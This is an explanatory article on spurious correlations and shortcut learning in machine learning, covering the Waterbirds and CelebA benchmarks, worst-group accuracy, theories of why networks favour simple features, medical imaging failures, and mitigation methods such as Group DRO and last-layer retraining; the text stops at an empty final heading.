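# Spurious correlations in machine learning and the use of added context to direct models to relevant evidence

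## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on it is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the data and the right answer that holds in the training examples but fails when conditions change. A model that relies on such a link can score well until it is tested on cases where the link is missing. The usual illustration is Clever Hans, a horse owned by the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten. In the early 1900s, Hans appeared to add, spell and tell the date by tapping his hoof. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

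In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in *Clever Hans* that a horse that seemed to do arithmetic was responding to its questioner's posture. Pfungst held up cards with numbers on them and asked Hans to tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present knew it. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 where he certainly could not. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unknowingly jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

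When the questioner knew the answer, the horse would tap the same number whether it was reading posture or doing arithmetic, so more questions of that sort could not have shown which it was doing. Pfungst had to construct cases in which the two methods would produce different numbers. Tests for spurious correlations in machine learning similarly use photographs and sentences in which the spurious cue and the relevant evidence lead to different answers.

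### The basic terms and a worked example

Suppose a model must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The photograph is the input, and the right answer is its label. A core feature, such as the bird's bill or feet, belongs to what the label means and stays predictive when conditions change. A spurious feature, or shortcut, such as the water behind a duck, predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of how to discover spurious features in image classifiers, separates the two by whether a feature is always part of the object. Limbs are core for the class "dog", while a vase or flowers that often appear next to an object are spurious. This definition works well enough for objects, but the paper describes even its more formal version as incomplete because it leaves out other factors that may link a feature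 to a label.

A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write a group as a pair *g* = (*y*, *a*), where *y* is the label and *a* is the spurious attribute. Relying on *a* can lead to errors because the same *a* occurs with more than one *y*. For example, some landbirds stand in front of a lake. An environment is one set of conditions under which people collected data, such as one hospital or one writer. Each environment usually contains several groups, in proportions that vary between environments. Data are out of distribution when they come from different conditions than the training data.

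Now take 1,000 training images: 475 waterbirds on water, 25 waterbirds on land, 475 landbirds on land and 25 landbirds on water. One model looks only at the background and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water. It gets 950 images right. Average accuracy is each group's accuracy *A* weighted by the group's share of the images, so the sum runs

0.475 × 1 + 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.025 × 0 = 0.95.

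Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of the four values of *A*. For this model it is 0%, both for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water. On a test set with 250 images from each group, the model gets 500 out of 1,000 right, no better than random guessing. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% only because the mixture of groups has changed.

Ordinary training works with the average. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it as the search for the parameters *θ* that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

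minimize over *θ*: (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*θ*; (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)),

where ℓ, the loss, is a number that grows as the prediction for input *x*ᵢ gets further from its label *y*ᵢ. The background appears nowhere in the formula, and each group counts in proportion to its size. Set a second model beside the first, one that goes by the bird alone and gets 90% right in every group. By worst-group accuracy it wins, 90 to 0. By average accuracy on the training mixture it loses, 90 to 95.

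For this reason, researchers now usually report both figures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy indicates how a model would perform if the test data were weighted heavily toward the group on which it does worst. To calculate it, someone must first identify the spurious feature and record its value for every test image.

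### Waterbirds and CelebA

The two standard tests are image datasets that Sagawa and colleagues set up in their present form. One of them, Waterbirds, combines images from two existing collections. The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs labeled with each bird's species and the exact pixels it covers. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards, as "waterbirds", and every other species as "landbirds". They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from the second collection, Places, using an ocean or a natural lake for water and a bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The 1,000-image example above has the same skew but equal numbers of the two kinds of bird, whereas about 77% of the birds in the real training set are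 landbirds.

For the other test they pasted nothing. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces with yes-or-no annotations for many attributes. Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature, and kept the collection's official division into training, validation and test images. (Validation images are the ones on which researchers compare settings before the final test.) *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the size of every group in both datasets:

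| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
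| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The two shortcuts differ in kind. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. In CelebA, a rule that labeled every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would be right only about 55% of the time, because most of the women are not blond either. Gender helps only with the men, 98% of whom are not blond in the training set, so a model that recognizes a man can almost ignore his hair. The resulting errors fall on blond men, who make up 1% of the training images according to *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024).

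Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, so that half of each kind of bird stands on water and half on land, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. When they reported average accuracy, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. A model that classified by background alone would therefore have an "average accuracy" of 95% despite getting half the test images wrong. They also warn that a balanced validation set is often unavailable in practice. In a real application, the validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

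Small groups also limit precision. CelebA has 180 blond men in its test set, so a gap of three percentage points between two methods amounts to five or six faces. Waterbirds has more images in its rare groups, but some of its labels are wrong, and a version with corrected labels now exists. The images within a group vary too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds and found that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably. Strictly, a score on "waterbirds on land" measures accuracy only on the particular species in that group.

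### What researchers mean by "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because a third variable influences both of the others. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) sorted 287 papers on the subject by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal reason. The most common reason, given in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Others were that the feature is not relevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that relying on it does harm (80 papers, 28%), and that a human would not use it (53 papers, 18%). A paper could count under several reasons. Bell and Wang had to interpret a good deal of loose wording, so the exact percentages are less reliable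 than the broader finding that very few papers use the statistical definition.

The meanings often pick out the same features, in which case the choice between them hardly matters. They pick out different features in a medical case that Bell and Wang discuss. In 2018, Zech and colleagues examined a deep learning model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. They used heatmaps of the model's activity, a form of saliency map (a picture of which parts of an input most affect a model's output). The heatmaps highlighted a small metal token in the corner of the image, which technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position was correlated with where the patient was, and pneumonia was more common in some places than others.

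The token does not cause pneumonia, it has nothing to do with the lungs, and no radiologist would base a diagnosis on it, so it is plainly spurious on the causal, relevance and human-likeness readings. Whether it generalizes depends on the hospital. It should predict about as well as before for new patients at the same three hospitals, provided the technicians keep their habits and the rates of disease stay the same, but there is no reason to expect it to work at a fourth. A hospital that tested the model only on its own patients could truthfully report that the correlation held. Whether the correlation does harm depends on where doctors use the model and what happens to a patient it gets wrong.

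The meanings also differ in cases outside medicine. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon's phase affects both. This correlation is not causal, but Bell and Wang note that it is stable and could work well for predicting tides. Mentions of some minority groups in online comments also have a stable correlation with abuse, because those groups receive so much of it, but a moderation model that relies on this correlation will penalize harmless comments that mention them. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced another image test, calls a feature that accompanies a class spurious if the classifier treats it as a feature of that class. This definition depends on the model instead of the data, so the same lake can be spurious for one model and not for another.

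The definition of a spurious feature given earlier, a feature that stops predicting the label when conditions change, belongs to the generalization family. It is the most common definition and the easiest to test. Bell and Wang fairly object that researchers rarely state which new conditions they mean, and that no correlation holds under every conceivable change. So a claim that a feature is spurious is complete only if it includes a specific change in conditions, such as a move to another hospital or to a test set in which half the waterbirds stand in a forest.

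### CLIP and the kinds of added context

The tests above were designed for models trained on the task itself, but many experiments use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of *N* images with their *N* texts, and raises the similarity of the two lists for the *N* true pairs while lowering it for the *N*² − *N* false ones. The trained model can classify images for a task it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description of each class, and the model picks the class whose description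 best matches the image. As *CHiLS* (2023) explains, a description that looks like a caption, such as "A photo of a waterbird.", works better than the bare class name. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an earlier standard network, on the large image collection ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network. CLIP was not trained on the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds, but it may have learned a similar correlation from the web, where most pictures of ducks show them on water.

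Because the class descriptions are ordinary text, a user can include more in them than the class name. This is one form of added context, which is information supplied beyond the input and its label. Forms of added context differ in what they contain and when the model receives them. A person can mark the evidence, for instance by outlining the bird in each training photograph or underlining the words that justify a verdict on a text. Such a marking, or a sentence that identifies the evidence, is called a rationale. A person can also describe the setting, so that CLIP compares the image with "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" rather than just "a photo of a waterbird". Or they can show the model other examples from the same environment, such as several more X-rays from the same hospital, and let it adapt to them. This is called in-context learning when the model adapts using material in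 the input, without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Added context can also be an instruction that accompanies the training examples and names the shortcut. One such instruction is the inoculation prompt, which asks for the unwanted behaviour only during training, so that the model does not adopt it in general.

Much of the literature on images uses "context" to mean the surroundings of an object. When *Spawrious* remarks that "even humans use context information to make decisions", it is referring to scenery, such as the grass around a cow. Context in that sense is frequently the shortcut itself, so giving a model "more context" would mean almost the opposite of what it means to somebody who writes prompts for a language model. From here on, "background" means the scene around the object, and "added context" means information that somebody supplies. If somebody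 gives CLIP a sentence about the forest behind a duck, the sentence is added context and the forest is background. Background, lighting and orientation are all contextual attributes of an image, which are properties that do not define its class.

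## Why models learn shortcuts, and cases where they failed

A model may learn a shortcut because the shortcut makes its predictions on the training data more accurate. Simple probability explains why a shortcut helps when the core feature is unreliable. But ordinary training often produces a model that relies on a shortcut even when the core feature is perfectly reliable and the shortcut adds nothing. Explaining this second case requires looking at how training works.

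Misleading correlations usually come from how people chose the data. Ye and colleagues trace them to several forms of selection bias. A dataset may be too small to show that the wrong rule fails, include far more of some groups than others, or contain a coincidence that a larger sample would have removed.

### When the shortcut is the best evidence available

Suppose that a core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut agrees with it 95% of the time. The two classes are equally common, and the features err independently given the label, so knowing that one of them is wrong about an example says nothing about the other. The best possible predictor then gives each feature a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right:

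core feature: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

shortcut: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

When both features point to the same class, the predictor adds their weights. When they conflict, it subtracts one weight from the other and follows the shortcut, which has the larger weight. The odds in favor of the core feature's answer are then 9 to 19, a probability of 9/28, or 32%.

Counting examples gives the same result. Out of 1,000 examples, both features predict correctly in 855, only the shortcut does in 95, only the core feature does in 45, and neither does in 5. The features conflict in 140 cases, and following the shortcut in all of them gives the correct answer in 95. The shortcut alone therefore gets 950 of the 1,000 right, and no rule that uses these two features can do better. The core feature changes only the predictor's confidence, which is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when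 they conflict.

As with the bird photographs, accuracy drops to 50% on data where the shortcut matches the label only half the time. More training data from the original source would not have prevented this, because the model would still have learned the same two weights.

The outcome depends on how reliable the core feature is. At 99% its weight would be ln 99 = 4.60, enough to outweigh the shortcut whenever the two conflict, and the weight grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%. A perfect core feature should therefore leave the shortcut with no influence. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that many standard tests have a perfect core feature. The bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds, and hair color determines it in CelebA. The best predictor for the training data would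 ignore the background in Waterbirds and the person's gender in CelebA, but models trained in the ordinary way use these shortcuts.

### Why networks rely on shortcuts they do not need

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each change from a small random batch of examples. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones fit the data equally well, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias is often useful because simple rules tend to work on new data too.

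Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with a precise measure of simplicity in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because one class has high values and the other has low values. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands along a line, so five bands need four pieces. The researchers built datasets with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. After training, they shuffled the values of one kind of feature among the examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 five-band features did not affect their performance. The result was the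 same with 249 five-band features.

They repeated the test with images, each a handwritten digit from MNIST stacked on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on their predictions. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

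In these datasets the simple feature was as good as the complicated ones, so relying on it did no harm until somebody broke the correlation. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature until it could predict only 95% of the labels, and kept several seven-band features that each predicted 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy feature alone and got about 95% of the test examples right. When the noisy feature was removed from the data, the same kinds of network reached 100%. Shah and colleagues tried many training settings and none fixed the problem, but they acknowledge that another variant of SGD might do better. They also conjecture, but do not show, that their findings extend from these artificial datasets to real ones.

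A more recent proof describes how a simple feature can crowd out a complicated one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small network whose inputs are strings of values that are each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values are the same or different, so neither value predicts the label alone. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in most examples. Early in training, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially and overtakes the other weights. The network soon becomes confident about the majority of examples, those in which the shortcut is right.

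This confidence makes the core feature harder to learn. With the usual logistic loss, each example's correction is proportional to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. An example that the model gets right with 50% confidence contributes 0.5, and one that it gets right with 99% confidence contributes 0.01. Most of the examples that could have taught the network to compare the first two values therefore stop having much effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for long enough inputs, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut.

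The proof covers only extreme correlations, in which the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stayed fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, in a separate set of units, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes an explanation. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute very little to each training update, so the exceptions account for a larger share. If the network is capable enough, that share may become large enough to push it toward the core feature. The shrinking influence of the examples that fit the shortcut could therefore either protect the shortcut or help correct it, depending on how many exceptions there are and how long training continues.

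A model can also favor a shortcut over the core feature when the shortcut is no simpler in Shah and colleagues' sense. Puli and colleagues constructed inputs of 300 numbers. One number was the core feature, which always equaled the label. Another was the shortcut, which agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 of these inputs and tested it on 1,000 more in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified every training example correctly but still got fewer than 40% of the test examples right.

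The explanation concerns the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). The margin is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss tends toward the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 1 on the core feature would do this. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to give the same margin wherever it is right. It is wrong for about 100 training examples, but the model can fit those through their noise, because each has its own pattern of random numbers. New examples have new noise, so this memorization doesn't help the model classify them. The model got about 90% of test examples right when the shortcut held, and about 30% when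 it did not.

Puli and colleagues prove that this preference for the shortcut arises when exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large, and there is enough noise to memorize. They also prove that, with more examples than dimensions, a linear model with the same margin on every training example would use only the core feature. The training data therefore contained enough information to avoid the shortcut, but the usual loss function led the model to prefer it.

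### How far the preference for simple features goes

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, cover both kinds of case with a broader idea than simplicity. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%. When they made the shortcut 64 times as strong as the core feature, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

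Hermann and colleagues also tried this with pictures of a colored circle and a colored square, in which each object's color carried one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the color of the object that covered more pixels, even when that color was the less reliable guide. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

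Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result. The results probably differ because of the data. Hermann and colleagues built each input from only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorize the exceptions. Puli and colleagues included 298 dimensions of noise. If this explanation is right, a linear model may be safe when the input contains little irrelevant detail but still fail when it contains a lot, as photographs and medical scans do.

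Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites work that found a preference for simple functions in networks with random weights, before any training, and attributed it to components such as the ReLU, a common activation function. If so, changing the training procedure would remove only part of the problem. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, cites evidence that networks learn the differences between class averages before they learn more complex statistics. But it adds that networks may instead favor the patterns that occur most often in the data, which happen to be simple. The experiments with artificial features can't settle whether networks favor simple patterns or frequent ones, because their designers decided how often each pattern would occur.

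The amount of training data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that describes both a rule and the labels the rule fails to predict. Suppose that a simple rule is right 95% of the time and a complicated rule is always right but takes 10,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the simple rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complicated rule gives the shorter message after about 35,000 examples. If both rules are always right, as with the digits and the photographs, the simple rule gives the shorter message however many examples there are. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order their theory predicts. They also warn that more data can do harm, since it may lead a network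 to learn a complicated cue that is itself unreliable.

Other results suggest that Shah and colleagues' networks were an extreme case. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that its networks did not ignore complex features when the simple features were predictive only within certain subgroups. The networks behaved more like a decision tree with several levels, in which simple features decide some cases and complex ones decide others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs. It treated the networks' top-ranked components as their most important features and found that, by this measure, networks do generally attend to the photograph. This is compatible with the original finding that the photographs had no effect on the predictions, because a network can contain information about a feature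 without using it in its answer.

### Failures that ordinary tests missed

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples they set aside from the same collection before training. This test can reveal that a model has merely memorized its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain the same shortcut with about the same reliability. The predictor with the 90% and 95% features would score about 95% on any held-out set from its original source. In the cases below, researchers discovered the reliance on shortcuts by dividing the test examples into groups or by withholding part of the input.

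One case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain. He then recorded whether a drain was visible for every pneumothorax in the test set.

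Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of model. Its AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This gap was not apparent from the overall AUC because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

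Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain already has a doctor who knows about the problem. A hospital that bought the model because of its overall AUC would mostly have been paying for its ability to recognize patients who were already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not erase the drains from the images and rerun the model, so the gap might partly reflect other differences between treated and untreated patients. Later studies make the drain a more convincing explanation. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) trained new models on another collection, CheXpert, and found a smaller gap in the same direction (AUC 0.85 with drains, 0.77 without). *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a previously reported difference in accuracy between male and female patients. The difference was statistically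 significant when the test set had its natural mix of drains, but not when men and women had drains equally often. The drain shortcut had apparently produced much of the apparent sex bias.

Shortcuts in text can be hard to see. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. A model shouldn't be able to answer reliably without reading the premise. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs. The model was right 89.4% of the time when trained on both sentences. The same kind of model trained on the hypothesis alone was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

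The clues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a sentence that contradicted a photograph's caption, many of them denied what the caption said. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, and the label is "contradiction" every time. Others wrote that the people in the picture were asleep, so the label for "is sleeping" is "contradiction" 86% of the time. For sentences that had to be true, writers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for "dog" or "outside" for "in a field". For sentences that might or might not be true, they made up a purpose, such as practicing for a race.

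The 61.6% accuracy shows that the shortcut exists in the data, but not how much a model given both sentences relies on it. Román Jaimes argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. This goes too far, because a model that compares the two sentences properly would also get the easy cases right. In a more informative test, he had language models edit premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis, with its telltale phrase, stayed the same. Before he retrained the model to deal with the problem, it got both the original and the edited version right for 63.5% of the pairs. If its errors had been independent and as rare as on the ordinary test, that figure would have been about 80%. Some of the shortfall may be due to odd machine-written premises, although he kept only those that a panel of language models unanimously approved.

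Muhammad Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick found a less obvious kind of shortcut in cancer pathology. Several groups have trained models to predict a tumor's molecular properties from microscope images, hoping to avoid slower and more expensive laboratory tests. Dawood's team examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

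Molecular properties tend to occur together. Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations well by detecting signs of MSI. To check for this, the researchers tested models within subgroups of patients who shared the related property, such as MSI-positive tumors or high-grade breast cancer. The University of Warwick's announcement of the study, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, reports that accuracy fell substantially within these subgroups but gives no figures.

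According to the announcement, the models predicted molecular properties with just over 80% accuracy on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for predictions from tumor grade alone. Tumor grade measures how abnormal the cells look, and pathologists already record it. Much of what the models contributed was therefore available from existing information.

A model that detects only MSI can't help a doctor who already knows that a patient's tumor has MSI and wants to know whether it also has a BRAF mutation. A test on patients from another hospital could miss this problem too. Unlike the links involving the chest drain or the phrase "nobody is", the link between BRAF mutations and MSI is a biological fact, so it may well hold at the other hospital.

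## The view that the shortcut should be removed

Many researchers try to stop a model from using a shortcut. They reason that nobody knows in advance how often the shortcut will hold where the model will be used. A metal token on a chest X-ray may help predict pneumonia at three hospitals and mean nothing at a fourth. They conclude that training should remove the influence of a feature that fails under new conditions, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate at the original three hospitals.

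The mathematical argument for this view is that average accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a guaranteed minimum for every mixture of the same groups, as long as the examples within each group stay similar. In the earlier bird example, the model that uses only the bird keeps its 90% accuracy on any mixture, while the one that uses the background would fall to 5% if the correlation reversed. Someone who doesn't know which mixture the model will be used on has a good reason to choose the first one.

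### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues turned this argument into a training method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). Instead of the overall average loss, it minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimize over *θ*: max over *g* of (1/*n*₉) Σ ℓ(*θ*; (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)), summing over the examples *i* in group *g*,

where *n*₉ stands for the number of training examples in group *g*. The method needs a group label for every training example, because it has to know which images show, say, waterbirds on land. The finished model does not need these labels to make predictions.

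The algorithm gives each group a weight, which it updates repeatedly. Each update multiplies the weight by *e* raised to the power *η* × loss, where *η* sets the step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 2. With *η* = 0.5, a large step chosen for illustration, the weights after one update are 0.14, 0.14, 0.36 and 0.36. The next changes to the model depend mostly on the two groups with the highest losses.

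The formula did not work on large networks without further changes. A large network can memorize its training set, which brings the loss of every group close to zero, including that of the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO then has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues used standard settings on CelebA, the network trained with Group DRO classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly, the same as with ordinary training.

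Sagawa and colleagues improved group DRO by making memorization harder. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, and they increased it by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With the same penalties, ordinary training reached only 21.3% and 37.8%, because a network that can no longer fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Because small groups are easier to memorize, they also added a term *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant and *n* is the number of training examples in the group. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

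Much of the improvement came from sampling each group equally often during training. This alone gave 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 83.3% on that of CelebA, a few points below Group DRO's best scores. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. Equal sampling got 64.8% there, slightly less than ordinary training, while Group DRO got 77.7%. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and Group DRO can give them more weight than equal sampling does.

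### Features that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses environments instead of groups. The developer has to know which hospital each X-ray came from, for example, but not whether it shows a metal token. IRM looks for features that allow one classifier to be the best possible in every environment:

minimize over *Φ* and *w*: Σ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ *Φ*), summing over environments *e*,

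provided that, in each environment, no other classifier *w*′ gives a lower *R*ᵉ(*w*′ ∘ *Φ*).

Here *Φ* turns the input into features, *w* turns the features into a prediction, and *R*ᵉ is the average loss in environment *e*. This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers add a penalty that grows as *w* moves away from the best classifier for each environment.

The log-odds weights from the previous section show why the condition can exclude a shortcut. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time in two environments, while the background is right 95% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The best weight for the core feature is 2.20 in both. The best weight for the background is 2.94 in the first environment and ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in the second, so no classifier that uses the background can be the best in both. If *Φ* leaves the background out, a single classifier can be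 the best in both. IRM can only exclude shortcuts whose reliability varies among the training environments. If the background were right 95% of the time in both, a classifier that used it would meet the condition.

### Correcting a trained model's mistakes

Group labels are expensive. To label online comments for a study of abuse detection, someone has to record every demographic group that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed using a first model's mistakes instead. They train a model in the ordinary way for a short time and collect the set *E* of training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model, counting each of these examples *λ* times:

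minimize over *θ*: *λ* Σ ℓ(*θ*; (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) over examples in *E* + Σ ℓ(*θ*; (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)) over all other examples.

The first model tends to learn the shortcut early, so its mistakes should be mostly exceptions to the shortcut. Waterbirds has 240 such exceptions among its 4,795 training images. If *E* contained exactly these and *λ* were 20, they would have the weight of 4,800 images, compared with 4,555 for the rest. The first round of training has to be short, because a model that has memorized the training data makes no mistakes on it, which would leave *E* empty.

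Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a small validation set, which the developer uses to choose *λ* and the length of the first round. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four image and text datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

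Last-layer retraining changes even less. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) began with a network trained in the ordinary way. Such a network computes a list of features, and its last layer combines them into a score for each class. They kept the features and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this step as logistic regression, a standard method that finds one weight per feature and takes minutes at most.

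Balanced data make the shortcut useless. When half the waterbirds in the data appear on water, the background predicts the bird type correctly 50% of the time, and its log-odds weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set.

### Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA

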